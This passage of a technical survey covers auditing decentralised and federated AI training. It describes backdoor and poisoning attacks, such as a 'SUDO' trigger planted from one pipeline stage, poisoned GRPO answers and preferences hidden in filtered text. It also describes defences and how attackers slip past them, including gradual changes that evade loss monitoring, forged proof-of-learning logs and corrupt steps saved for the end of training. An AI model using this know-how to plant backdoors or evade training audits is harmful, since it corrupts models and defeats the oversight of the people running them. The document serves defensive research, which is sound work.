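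The largest model in these tests had 818,000 weights. Since the resources needed grow in proportion to the number of weights, an adapter with four million would need about 40 minutes and up to 1.1 gigabytes per round without the shortcut. On the same machine, a full update for a model with 72 billion weights would take about 16 months, or roughly one month with the shortcut. So these proofs might be practical for an adapter, but they are far from practical for pre-training a large model.

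### Running other checks on hidden updates

EIFFeL, a system by Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, can enforce a wider choice of rules. It uses secret sharing, which splits a number among several parties so that no small group can read it. For instance, a hospital could hide the number 5 by drawing the line 5 + 3x and giving three parties its heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 11 and 14. Any two parties can combine their heights to reconstruct the line and find its height at x = 0, which is 5, but one party alone cannot.

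Shares can also be added. If another hospital hides 2 with the line 2 + 4x, its shares are 6, 10 and 14. The parties add their shares to get 14, 21 and 28. These lie on the line 7 + 7x, which gives the correct total, 7, at x = 0, and nobody has seen the 5 or the 2. EIFFeL extends this idea to checking. Participants jointly verify that each hidden update satisfies a public rule, and leave out those that fail.

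The rule can limit an update's length or compare the update with one that the coordinator computed from its own clean data. In tests with 100 participants, most of them run with 10% of participants malicious, these checks usually protected accuracy about as well as they did on visible updates. A round took 2.4 to 20.5 seconds, and each participant exchanged 13 to 132 megabytes.

However, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues first compressed the updates to between 1,000 and 10,000 numbers. The 132 megabytes is about 3,300 times the size of the largest compressed update, if it is stored as ordinary 32-bit numbers. Compression also lowered accuracy by about 7% on the largest model, which had only 273,000 weights. The guarantee holds only if fewer than a third of the participants are malicious, and the overhead grows with the square of the number of participants.

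EIFFeL checks each update on its own, so it cannot run Krum, which compares updates with one another. BREA, an earlier system, runs a version of Krum on hidden updates, but it reveals the distances between them and took 18.5 times as long as EIFFeL with 250 participants. EIFFeL's rule for checking updates must also be public, so attackers can test their updates against it before sending them.

Dishonest participants can also try to stop the training. According to Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, RoFL has to abandon a training round when it finds an invalid update, so one participant could block every round. EIFFeL removes the update and continues. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) also achieves this, and needs only three rounds of messages however many participants there are, whereas the best earlier system needed more as the group grew. Participants do about 1.6 times as much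 computation as in that system. Armadillo guarantees that hostile participants can affect the result only by misreporting their inputs within the permitted range, but that may be enough for a well-made backdoor.

Encryption that lets a coordinator add up updates without decrypting them causes the same difficulty. Mastour, Haidar and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks in Homomorphically Encrypted Federated Learning*, monitor the combined model while it is in use instead of screening the encrypted updates. They look for neurons that show little activity on clean images and unusually high activity on others. The method rejected every poisoned image in their tests, but it needs a small clean dataset and does not identify the participant responsible.

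### Checking a coordinator that nobody else can watch

*Repurposing Backdoors for Good* (Qin, Yang and Tang, 2026) points out that a dishonest coordinator can silently drop or alter updates under secure aggregation. It proposes that a participant plant a harmless, short-lived backdoor in its own update and look for it in the next shared model. If the backdoor is missing, the coordinator has probably tampered with the sum of the updates. On a mid-sized image classifier, this test was over 1,000 times faster than cryptographic proofs. The test works because secure aggregation hides the backdoor from the coordinator, but hostile participants can hide harmful backdoors in the same way.

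*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose coordinator sees every update and rejects those that point in a different direction from the average. The coordinator then publishes a proof that it followed this rule on all the updates it received. Other participants and outside auditors can check the proof without seeing any update. The researchers chose this simple rule because the median and Krum involve sorting or many comparisons, which take a lot of computation to prove.

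Under attack, the rule lost 2.7 percentage points of accuracy on average, compared with 2.8 for the median and 4.1 for Krum. These tests used small classifiers with 20 or 30 participants and did not measure backdoors. The proofs took minutes to create and check, and hundreds of megabytes to store.

The proof hides which updates the coordinator rejected and how many. This denies attackers useful feedback, but an honest hospital with unusual patients would not learn that the filtering rule had excluded its update. An auditor could confirm that the coordinator applied the rule correctly without knowing whether the rule treated that hospital fairly.

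### Trusted hardware

Some processors contain a trusted execution environment, an isolated area designed to stop even the machine's owner from reading or altering what is inside. A coordinator could run Krum or a behavioural test there on the unencrypted updates and release only the combined model. In principle, this would restore most of the checks that secure aggregation removes, without requiring a proof for every weight.

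Participants need to know which program is running before they send anything. *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024) describes a system in which the operator publishes the program's source code and a hash, a short fingerprint of the finished program. Before uploading its data, a phone checks that the program inside the hardware has the same fingerprint and acceptable settings, and that the hardware itself created the encryption key.

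Google has built its recent systems on this idea. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) argues that purely cryptographic aggregation scales poorly and is vulnerable to attackers with many false identities. It proposes trusted hardware running open-source code, so that outsiders can verify how the servers handle data. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) sketches a prototype for training large models this way.

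Deployments so far have analysed data rather than audited training. Gboard uses the technique to discover new words. For the Recorder app on Pixel phones, Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* describes a language model that runs inside the hardware and answers questions about how people use the app, such as what topic they are discussing. The system releases only totals with added noise. An auditor could use a similar system to count how many private training examples pair a harmful request with a compliant answer. The noise would make the count less useful for rare examples, though, and might hide a few poisoned ones entirely.

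These guarantees depend on chips from AMD, Intel and others working correctly, as Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* says. *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks*, a Google paper by Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues (2026), identifies several indirect signals in the company's own platform that an insider could use to get round its privacy guarantees, and shows how to reduce two of them with differential privacy. Trusted hardware also can't verify that the data entering it are genuine, so if a participant uploads poisoned examples, it will run the computation correctly on them.

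### Separating distribution from privacy

Much of the evidence is lost because of secrecy, which dividing the training among several parties does not by itself require. Covenant-72B, for example, was trained on public web text, and participants downloaded one another's compressed updates. An auditor could search that text much as a single developer could, and anyone who had saved the updates could examine each participant's contribution. A single developer that pools its data from the start has no record of separate contributions.

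The table shows what a coordinator, or an auditor with the same access, can do in each situation. It leaves out the proofs and hardware described above.

| Task | One developer, pooled data | Several parties, public data, visible updates | Several parties, private data, visible updates | Several parties, private data, secure aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the training examples | Yes | Yes, if participants used the data they reported | Only the owners can | Only the owners can |
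| Compare or test each party's update | No separate updates exist | Yes | Yes | No |
| Trace a behaviour | To the examples | To a participant, and perhaps to the examples | To a participant | To a round at best |
| Remove the cause and retrain | Yes | Yes, with enough computing power | With the other participants' help | With their help, once someone has identified the source |

When the training data are public, the main new uncertainty is whether each participant trained on the text it reported. Checking this requires evidence about the computation, for example from repeating some of the training steps, which is possible because the checker can obtain the same inputs.

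Privacy can also block an audit when there is only one developer. A company that trains on its customers' confidential messages may be unable to show them to an outside auditor, just as a hospital in a federation cannot show its records to the coordinator. But the company can still search all the training data itself, which nobody in a federation of hospitals can do.

A federation can also choose who sees the updates. In the system of Lesaignoux and colleagues, only the coordinator sees them. Three hospitals might agree to show theirs to one auditor under a duty of confidentiality, and the auditor could then use robust aggregation and behavioural tests again. The hospitals would have to trust the auditor with whatever the updates reveal about their patients. The risk would be smaller if the auditor had no control over the adapter that the hospitals train, since NeuroImprint depends on tampering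 with the adapter before training.

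## Training that splits the model or exchanges generated text

Robust averaging, behavioural tests and proofs about hidden updates all assume that each participant sends a change to the whole model or to a whole adapter, but two designs for training large models don't work this way. Under pipeline parallelism, each participant holds only some of the layers and exchanges intermediate results with its neighbours. In decentralised reinforcement learning, participants can send text the model has generated, which others use to update the weights.

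### What passes between pipeline stages

Suppose three participants split a tiny model into three stages, each with a single weight. The first stage multiplies its input by 3, the second by 2 and the third by 0.5, so an input of 2 becomes 6, then 12, then 6. Researchers call the intermediate values activations.

If the correct output is 7, the weights need adjusting. With a loss of half the squared error, the third participant sends back −0.5, the gradient of the loss with respect to the 12 it received. The second participant multiplies this by its input to get the gradient for its weight, −0.5 × 6 = −3. At a learning rate of 0.01, it should raise the weight from 2 to 2.03. It also sends −0.5 × 2 = −1 back to the first participant.

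The second participant has now sent 12 and −1, but nobody else has seen its weight. An observer could work it out here by dividing 12 by 6, but a real stage can have hundreds of millions of weights, and very different weights can give almost the same outputs on the training data. A dishonest participant might run a stage that doubles every number except 7, which it triples. Unless a 7 arrived, its messages would be the same as an honest participant's.

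A single developer can split a large model across its own chips in the same way, but that developer can read every stage's weights at any time.

Rules such as Krum and the median need several participants' versions of the same thing. *Position* (Lu, Dai and colleagues, 2024) points out that a run with only one pipeline has no second version of any stage, so each stage has to use the numbers it receives from the previous one without comparing them to anything. Activations also vary more with the training data than gradients do, so an average is a poorer standard of comparison. In the paper's experiments, a hostile participant that flipped signs and added noise could stop a language model from learning. Such an attack is at least easy to notice, because the model's performance collapses.

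### A backdoor planted from one stage

In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) tested an attacker who wanted the finished model to answer harmful requests whenever the prompt contained the word "SUDO", and otherwise to work normally. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2 1B Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, on conversations about finance. They split the model into four stages of four layers each and gave the attacker control of the second. The attacker never saw the prompts or answers as text, and could not change the data or the other stages.

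The researchers used another model, Llama Guard 3, to classify the replies to harmful requests. It rated about 80% of them safe without the trigger and 6% with it. The attacker did not cause the roughly 20% rated unsafe without the trigger, since fine-tuning on the finance data had the same effect when nobody attacked.

Because the attacker introduced its change gradually, the attack barely affected the validation loss, the prediction error on held-out examples that developers usually watch during training. When the attacker made the whole change at the start, the loss jumped. Further safety training erased the sudden change, but when the change had been gradual, the model still answered more than 60% of harmful requests that contained the trigger.

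The attacker needed a copy of the complete starting model and had to know which layers it would hold. Neither is much of an obstacle when participants fine-tune an open model, because anyone can download the model and an attacker can prepare for every stage it might hold. Pre-training may be safer in this respect. In Pluralis' Agora system, no party ever has the full weights, so an outside contributor would have no complete model to prepare the attack on.

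Ersoy and colleagues used only one small model and one fine-tuning dataset, and tested no defence during training. They also assigned each stage to a single participant. If several participants had held copies of the second stage and averaged their weights, this would presumably have diluted the backdoor, and the honest participants could have compared their weights with the attacker's. *Backdoor in the Middle*, a post from Gensyn, where two of the researchers work, warns that people may assume a participant with only a middle stage is harmless, since nobody sees the whole model during training.

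### SENTINEL's running averages

The best-developed defence for pipelines is SENTINEL, from researchers at Pluralis. Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, place trusted verifiers between the stages, and all activations and gradients pass through them. For each stage, a verifier keeps a running average of the activations from all participants who hold a copy of that stage:

new average = 0.9 × old average + 0.1 × mean of the latest activations

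If the old average of one activation is 0.50 and the latest mean is 0.60, the new average is 0.51. The verifier keeps a similar average for gradients, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. It then uses four measures of how far each participant's numbers are from the average, including the mean absolute difference and the share of entries with the opposite sign.

The limit for each measure depends on how much honest participants normally vary. Suppose their recent distances have a median of 0.10 and quartiles of 0.08 and 0.12. The standard rule allows 1.5 times the gap between the quartiles, or 0.06, on either side of the median, so a distance of 0.17 counts as a violation. SENTINEL adjusts the 1.5 during training to keep false alarms below a chosen rate, such as 1%. It bans a participant after five violations, but 100 clean steps in a row cancel one violation. When a verifier flags a participant,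 it warns the verifiers further along so they do not flag honest participants who received corrupted numbers.

In the main tests, 128 participants trained a model of 0.6 billion weights in 16 stages. Each stage had eight participants, two of them hostile. The table gives some of the results. The F1 score combines the share of banned participants who were hostile with the share of hostile participants who were banned.

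| Attack | F1 score (%) | Final loss with SENTINEL | Final loss without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations replaced by zeros | 100 | 3.81 | 11.76 |
| Activations from 100 steps earlier | 94.1 | 3.84 | 7.68 |
| Noise added to activations | 88.0 | 3.83 | 3.89 |
| Gradients from 100 steps earlier | 100 | 3.83 | 10.16 |
| About 10% of gradient signs flipped | 0 | 3.98 | 3.99 |

Without any attack, the final loss was 3.82. Dolatabadi and colleagues report F1 scores above 90% in their introduction and above 85% in their conclusion. On this dataset, the F1 score was above 90% for 16 of the 24 attacks. It was zero for four attacks, all of which flipped the signs of gradients. With three hostile participants out of eight and several kinds of attack at once, the score was 87% to 90%, and for a model with 4 billion weights it was 80%.

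The attacks that SENTINEL missed mostly did little damage to the loss. The researchers also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that an attacker who stays within the limit can shift the end point of training only by an amount proportional to that limit. These results are reassuring if the attacker wants to ruin the model but, like the guarantees for robust averaging, they do not rule out a backdoor.

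Every attack in these experiments was meant to disrupt training, and Dolatabadi and colleagues state that backdoors are out of scope. One attacker knew how SENTINEL worked and steered its own numbers towards a chosen target while imitating the running average. SENTINEL caught it every time. However, without any checks that attack raised the loss to 7.78, so it was very different from a slow backdoor.

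Nobody appears to have tested SENTINEL against the attack by Ersoy and colleagues. It might miss the attack, because a running average adapts to gradual change and ordinary training data would not contain the trigger. But the attacker's altered weights probably also change its activations on ordinary text slightly, and a verifier with several honest copies of the stage might detect this. SENTINEL needs those copies, since it assumes that fewer than half of the participants at each stage are hostile. It also requires honest participants at the first and last stages, and an initial period in which everyone is honest (1,000 steps in these tests).

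Lu and colleagues earlier proposed a stricter check that duplicates each participant's work. In principle, this could also reveal altered weights that don't worsen the loss, because an honest copy of the stage would give slightly different outputs. But it uses half the machines for checking. Dolatabadi and colleagues put its throughput at 6,483 tokens per second, compared with 12,966 for SENTINEL.

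### One reward for a whole answer

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training makes its successful attempts more likely. In a common version called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the model writes several answers to the same question, and a simple program scores each one, such as 1 for a correct final result and 0 for a wrong one. Participants can divide up the answer-writing and exchange only text, which takes far less bandwidth than exchanging weights.

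What matters for training is how an answer compares with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If four answers earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the correct answer has an advantage of 1.73. Training applies that advantage to every token in the answer, making them all more likely. If the answer opens with an irrelevant slogan and then solves the problem, the model learns the slogan along with the solution.

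In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) exploited this while training 1.5-billion-weight models on school mathematics and programming. One participant in four was hostile and could influence the others only through the answers it sent. The table shows how often the honest participants' models picked up the unwanted behaviour, and how well two defences worked.

| Unwanted behaviour | Without a defence | Probability check | Judging model |
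|---|---|---|---|
| Slogan at the start of the reasoning | Almost 100% within 40 rounds | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| "2 + 2 = 5" or "2 × 2 = 5" | About 90% | Did not stop it | It spread until round 50, then faded |
| Loading the attacker's code library | Over 50% | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| Needlessly long answers | Length more than doubled | Did not stop it | Did not stop it |

Attack success rates reached up to 100% within 50 rounds. The attacks also worked on a model with 3 billion weights. Withholding the correct results from participants did not help, because attackers could usually work them out. A penalty for moving too far from the original model did not help either, and mainly slowed legitimate learning.

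The attacker's influence depends partly on how good the honest answers are. If three of four answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of only 0.58, a third of the earlier figure. The attacker's influence also depends on how participants divide the work. When all of them answered the same questions, the slogan attack failed if the hostile share was very low. When each participant chose its own questions, reducing the hostile share barely weakened the false-equation attack, because the attacker wrote every answer in its groups.

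None of these attacks targeted refusals or used an artificial trigger. The false equation comes closest to a backdoor because it appears only in problems that involve adding or multiplying 2 and 2. An evaluator who tested the model on general arithmetic might miss it.

A single developer that runs GRPO on its own machines generates all the answers itself, so it does not face this threat. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes GRPO as essentially robust to poisoned preference data in that setting, because no outsider supplies preference data. It identifies decentralised GRPO with untrusted participants as an exception.

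### Probability checks and a judging model

The probability check runs each incoming answer through the receiver's copy of the model and requires every token to be among the 50 most likely at its position. An answer with a slogan suddenly inserted fails this test. The false equation can pass because even an unpoisoned model gives "5" some probability after "2 + 2 =". The long answers passed because the attacker had sampled many answers from the model being trained and sent the longest correct ones. The check works only if all participants have the same weights.

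The other defence uses a separate language model as a judge to check whether each answer is correct and free of irrelevant or malicious content. Answers that fail this check receive zero reward. A judge with 14 billion parameters, prompted to reason before deciding, accepted 1.5% of the answers with false equations and 3.8% of those with the slogan. Without the reasoning step, it accepted 86% of the answers with the slogan.

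The judge also rejected about a quarter of the good solutions that came with the mathematics dataset. A judge with 32 billion weights accepted 96% of those solutions but let through 37% of the slogans, often without mentioning them in its reasoning. Blagoev and colleagues suspect that larger models focus on the task and ignore additions. When they used the model in training as its own judge, it ended up accepting everything, because it was rewarded for learning from high-scoring answers but not for spotting malicious ones.

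The attackers in these experiments did not try to evade either defence. Blagoev and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might add text that persuades the judge to approve an answer, and leave this for future work.

### TOPLOC in INTELLECT-2

Prime Intellect used a different kind of check in the first large decentralised reinforcement learning run. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how volunteers' machines generated answers to mathematics and programming problems to train a model with 32 billion weights. The company's trusted cluster did all the weight updates, so no volunteer could alter the weights directly. Generating answers took about 4.5 times as much computation as the updates, so it was worth giving that work to outsiders.

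The company needed evidence that volunteers had used the current model and not one that takes less compute to run. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) designed a compact fingerprint for this in *TOPLOC*. After every 32 tokens, the volunteer's software takes the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer and encodes them in 258 bytes. A trusted validator then runs the finished text through its own copy of the model and compares the activations. This is up to 100 times faster than generating the text, because the validator processes all of it in one pass instead of token by token.

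Different chips round numbers differently, so the validator allows small discrepancies. One of its tests counts how many of the 128 values have a mismatched exponent, the part of a number that sets its approximate size. In the experiments, honest runs on different hardware and software had at most 28 mismatches. Runs with a hidden instruction to praise tacos had at least 67, and runs with a different model had at least 125. With a limit of 38 mismatches, TOPLOC made no errors on these cases.

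However, TOPLOC checks which model processed the text, and a different model could have written it. A volunteer could generate an answer with a small model, run it through the correct one and submit a valid fingerprint. This would presumably also work for an answer that a person wrote or edited. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that small-model text can pass and that slight changes to the weights are hard to detect. *TensorCommitments* (2026) describes changes designed to stay within the tolerance at the last layer while altering the meaning of the output.

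INTELLECT-2 therefore included further checks. Validators examined token probabilities, because text from a smaller model contains a cluster of unlikely tokens. They also required each answer to reach the maximum length or end with a stop token that had a probability above 0.1, so volunteers could not save computation by cutting answers short. A fixed formula assigned the questions, which would have prevented the false-equation attacker from choosing suitable ones. If a submission failed, the system rejected it, penalised the volunteer and removed them from the run.

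These checks were mainly designed to catch volunteers who cut corners. A test of the distribution of probabilities might not detect a few planted words in an answer thousands of tokens long. Volunteers' machines also ran the code that the model wrote. Validators checked that reported rewards fell within the permitted range, but that check alone would not expose a volunteer who reported a reward of 1 for a wrong answer.

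Fixing the random choices in advance would give an attacker much less control over the generated text. A language model normally draws each token at random according to its probabilities, and a seed determines the draws. If the validator knows the seed, it can predict almost every token. *DiFR* (2025) uses this to verify outputs despite small numerical differences, and reports that it leaves the party generating the text almost no freedom. Fixing the seed should also stop the attack with long answers, which depended on picking from many samples. Blagoev and colleagues reason that if the calculations were also exactly reproducible, participants could detect any deviation.

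### Auditing text compared with auditing weights

An auditor can search an archive of answers much as a single developer can search its training data, and can also see who sent each answer and when. An auditor cannot search weight updates this way, and if the model is split into pipeline stages, there may be no separate record of each participant's weights. The answers may also contain no private data, as in INTELLECT-2, so there is less reason to hide them.

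But reading the text may reveal nothing. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to love a particular target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, while giving short answers to ordinary requests. They then removed every answer in which a filter or another model found any trace of the target. The remaining answers looked harmless. One, for example, explained an API as "A software intermediary". Models trained on these answers still came to favour the target. For Reagan, the success rates in three models were 6%, 74% and 96%, compared with zero after training on clean answers.

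None of 11 defences that screened or rewrote the data consistently stopped this, even when the judging model had a full description of the attack or another model paraphrased every answer. The researchers also made a version of the attack that is activated by a password. However, most of their datasets contained only poisoned answers, and the effect weakened as the poisoned share fell. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates given answers, so it is unclear how much one participant could achieve with this attack in reinforcement learning.

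Earlier experiments transmitted preferences through lists of numbers, but that effect now looks fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that it depended on the size of the adapter and disappeared when all the weights were trained. One model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when given the same standard opening instruction as in training, but in 12.9% without it, compared with 8.9% before training. The same paper found no transfer in Llama 3.1, whereas the 74% for Reagan in *Phantom Transfer* came from a Llama 3.1 model. Preferences hidden in ordinary prose may therefore be more robust than those hidden in numbers.

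An attacker can hide a preference in text only if it has some choice over what the text says. A shared seed removes most of that choice, so checking how a participant produced an answer may protect the model better than reading the answer. But this check requires everyone to use the same model. When participants train different models, a receiver without a copy of each model cannot reproduce the others' answers and has to rely mainly on judging the text.

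## Checking that the training computation was done as agreed

The simplest way to check a computation is to repeat it. Anyone with the agreed data, program and starting weights can run the same training steps and compare the results with the participant's. This can expose a participant who skipped work, changed the program or secretly trained on other data. Repeating every step would double the computation, so most methods repeat only some of them.

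### Recomputation from saved checkpoints

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) describes the basic method. During training, a participant saves the weights every k steps. It also logs which examples it used in each step, a hash of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate. It then publishes an encrypted, signed copy of the log. This commits the participant to the log's contents, so it cannot later invent data that would explain its results.

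The verifier decrypts the log and works through it in three stages:

1. It checks the starting weights, which must either look random in the way the participant claims or come from a model that has already passed verification.
2. It loads one saved set of weights and repeats the next k steps with the logged examples and settings.
3. It measures the distance between its own result and the next saved weights, and accepts the steps if the distance is below a tolerance δ.

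To save work, the verifier repeats only the few largest updates from each pass through the data. Jia and colleagues reasoned that honest training moves in small steps, while a forged log would probably contain large jumps. They argued that forging a log would take at least as much computation as training the model. They intended the method for settling who owns a stolen model and for checking the work of untrusted participants.

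### Why honest repeats give different numbers

The method needs a tolerance because two honest runs of the same step rarely agree exactly. Computers round the result of almost every operation, so the order of operations can change the final result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it gets 100.4 and rounds this to 100, then adds the second 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

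A graphics chip splits a long sum among thousands of parallel units, and different chips combine the parts in different orders, which can change the result. *Hawkeye* (2026) points out that even one chip can give different results if it schedules the work differently. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists further causes. Some chips round once when they calculate a × b + c, and others round twice. Apple's graphics chips treat extremely small numbers as zero, while Nvidia's normally keep them. Different makers' random number generators also produce different sequences from the same seed, so two runs that use random numbers can diverge immediately.

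A tolerance wide enough for this noise also lets through small deliberate changes, and a backdoor may need only a small change. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) showed in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* how to exploit both the tolerance and the choice of steps. Their attackers already had a finished model and wanted to forge a log for it with less work than training it would take.

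An earlier attack relied on a loose setting, k = 100 and δ = 0.1, under which the repeated weights could differ from the logged ones by 10% after 100 steps. A verifier could defeat it by saving weights more often. The attacks by Fang and colleagues worked across different settings and needed a fraction of the earlier attack's computation. One exploited the rule that the verifier repeats only the largest updates. The attacker made those updates valid and left invalid ones among the rest.

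A tolerance that shrinks with the size of the update stopped all the known attacks, but Fang and colleagues could not prove that it would stop new ones. They concluded that a provable guarantee would require a better theory of how noise affects training. None of these attackers planted a backdoor, but a backdoor attacker could exploit the same weaknesses, because the verifier would not select a small poisoned update for checking, and the update would be within tolerance if it were checked.

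### Exact repeats and a referee

The alternative is to remove the noise. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) introduces RepOps, a software library that performs the operations in every sum in the same order on every supported chip. Honest participants therefore get bit-for-bit identical results, and any difference proves that somebody deviated.

Verde uses this to settle disputes. A client gives the same training job to at least two participants and compares hashes of their final weights. If the hashes differ, a referee looks for the step where the two runs first diverged. Suppose the job has 8,000 steps and each participant saved its state every 400 steps. The referee compares the 20 hashes from each side and finds the first interval in which they disagree. The participants repeat those 400 steps and report a hash every 20 steps, then repeat the first disputed 20 and report a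 hash for every step. The referee can then identify the step where the runs diverged, after each participant has repeated 420 steps, about 5% of the job.

A single training step of a large model is still too much for a weak referee to run, so the participants split the step into operations, such as one matrix multiplication, and hash the inputs and outputs of each. The referee finds the first operation on which they disagree. If one participant used the wrong operation or input, the referee can tell from the agreed model and the earlier hashes. If they disagree only about the output, the referee runs that one operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

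The client gets the correct result as long as at least one participant is honest, which is a much weaker requirement than an honest majority. But if all of them collude, there is no dispute to settle and the client accepts a false result. Every job has to run at least twice, and RepOps made training a Llama model with a billion weights take 67% longer on an A100 chip and 374% longer on an older T4. This version worked only with 32-bit numbers and one chip per participant, whereas large training runs use many chips and usually lower precision.

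Donaghy and colleagues removed the restriction to one chip with OPEN-1B, a model with 1.6 billion weights that Gensyn released in September 2026. They trained it on a cluster, but anyone can repeat any step on a single computer and get the same bits, whether it has an Nvidia chip, an Apple chip or only an ordinary processor. To make this possible, they fixed the order in which the cluster combined its gradients and arranged the training data in one sequence that does not depend on the number of machines. They published the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. No volunteer could repeat the whole run at home, so the plan is for many auditors to check different steps.

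One company trained OPEN-1B on its own cluster, so for now the method helps outsiders check a single developer. In a decentralised run, every participant would have to use the same reproducible software and accept the slowdown. In return, exact comparison would protect honest participants from false accusations. If a tolerance wrongly rejected 1% of honest steps, an auditor who checked 1,000 of them would make about ten false accusations.

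### Checking each step before the next

If a verifier finds a corrupt step only after training has finished, all later steps have built on it. *Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposed Proof-of-Training-Steps, in which an auditor checks a step before the next one begins. The participant reports its batch of data, its settings and its new weights. The auditor loads the old weights, keeps the early layers fixed, repeats the step for the last layers only, and compares those layers with the participant's.

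This shortcut works for one step because a layer's gradient depends on the weights at the start of the step, which are the same for both parties. Over several steps, the participant's early layers change while the auditor's stay fixed, so the comparison becomes less reliable. The check was sometimes three times faster than training, as with Falcon3-1B. It could hardly be much faster, because the auditor still has to run the batch forwards through the whole model, which accounts for about two of the usual six operations per weight and token.

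The researchers fine-tuned four chat models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights. The dishonest participant reported a clean batch but trained on one with poisoned examples, which taught the model to refuse any request containing a trigger. When 10% of the batch was poisoned, the attack success rate was between 16% and 56%. In most of the models, the participant's last layer then also differed noticeably more from the auditor's than an honest participant's would. In Llama-3.2-1B, the last layer revealed the attack only when half the batch was poisoned. Checking a few more layers allowed earlier detection. Participants who secretly added up to three poisoned steps were easier to catch, because their weights had moved further.

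The method assumes that the auditor has the declared batch and the same hardware as the participant. It doesn't suit adapters, which leave the last layers unchanged. Seddik and colleagues have not tried it on larger models or pre-training.

An attacker who knew which layers the auditor repeats could probably get around the check by training honestly, reporting the honestly trained last layers, and replacing the early layers with poisoned ones. In experiments by Ersoy and colleagues, an attacker who controlled only the second quarter of a model's layers planted a working backdoor. The tests of Proof-of-Training-Steps covered poisoned batches and hidden steps, but not this kind of substitution.

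### The odds of random auditing

An auditor can save more by checking only some steps, chosen at random. If it checks each step with probability a, an attacker who needs m corrupt steps escapes with probability

(1 − a)^m

If each corrupt step independently has probability a = 0.1 of being caught, an attacker who needs 20 corrupt steps escapes detection with probability 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12, and one who needs 50 escapes with probability 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005.

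| Corrupt steps needed | Chance of escape, 1% checked | Chance of escape, 10% checked | Share to check for a 99% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 99% |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 90% |
| 20 | 0.82 | 0.12 | 21% |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.005 | 9% |

These odds assume that the attacker cannot predict which steps the auditor will check, so the auditor should choose them only after the participant has committed to its result. The odds also assume that a check always exposes a corrupt step. If a check works only 90% of the time, the chances of escape in the 10% column rise from 0.12 to 0.15 for 20 steps and from 0.005 to 0.009 for 50.

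One detection must also end the attack, so the auditor has to undo the attacker's earlier steps and keep the attacker out. On an open network, the attacker might return under another name. If each identity has a 12% chance of completing 20 corrupt steps, the chance that at least one of ten identities succeeds is about 73%.

The assumption that an attack needs many steps is the hardest to justify. Donaghy and colleagues point out that a few training examples can be enough for a backdoor. If those examples fit into one batch, the attacker needs to corrupt only one step, and an auditor who checks 10% of steps will miss it 90% of the time. The main obstacle to such an attack is that later honest training may remove the backdoor.

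### Injection and washing-out as a Markov chain

*The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2026) studied this competition between planting a backdoor and washing it out. In its setting, a coordinator repeatedly hands the model to a randomly chosen participant, who trains it for one step and returns it. The participant is hostile with probability p and honest with probability q = 1 − p.

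The backdoor takes τ hostile steps to plant and survives up to π honest steps in a row. One more honest step makes it ineffective, but any hostile step before then restores it to full strength. The researchers treat this as a Markov chain, a process in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. Once the backdoor is in place, the average number of steps until it disappears is

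(1 − q^(π+1)) / (p q^(π+1))

If half the participants are hostile and π is 5, removing the backdoor takes six honest steps in a row, which happens after 126 steps on average. How soon the backdoor returns depends on how honest steps affect a partly planted one. In the attacker's best case, they have no effect, so a single hostile step restores the backdoor, after an average wait of two steps. The backdoor is then present 126/128 = 98% of the time. In the attacker's worst case, one honest step erases all partial progress. If τ is 10, the backdoor then takes 1,024 steps on average to return and is present 11% of the time. If one participant in ten is hostile, the backdoor is present 47% of the time in the attacker's best case and nearly 0% in the worst.

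Washing-out alone is therefore unreliable, so the coordinator also audits 10% of steps. In the model, an audit detects a corrupt step 90% of the time. The coordinator then rejects the update and cuts that participant's weight in the random selection by a fifth. After five detections, the participant has about a third of its original weight. As hostile participants get fewer turns, the runs of honest steps between them grow long enough to wash out the backdoor.

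The researchers tested this on a small image classifier with 100 participants, half of them hostile. After 10,000 steps, the attack success rate was 99.5% without audits and 7.2% with them. Accuracy stayed at about 80%, and the audits added less than 3% to the training time.

Fitting the model to a shorter run of this attack gave a best match of τ = 2 and π = 27, which is very favourable to the attacker. Two corrupt steps go undetected about 83% of the time, so the audits rarely prevent any one attempt. The audits work because the attacker has to keep planting the backdoor and loses influence whenever the coordinator catches an attempt.

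For the same reason, the defence fails if the attacker knows when training will end, because it can save its corrupt steps for the last few turns. Seddik and colleagues assume that the coordinator keeps the schedule and the end date secret. This would be difficult in an open project that announces how many tokens it will train on. The penalties also become ineffective if a participant can come back under a new identity.

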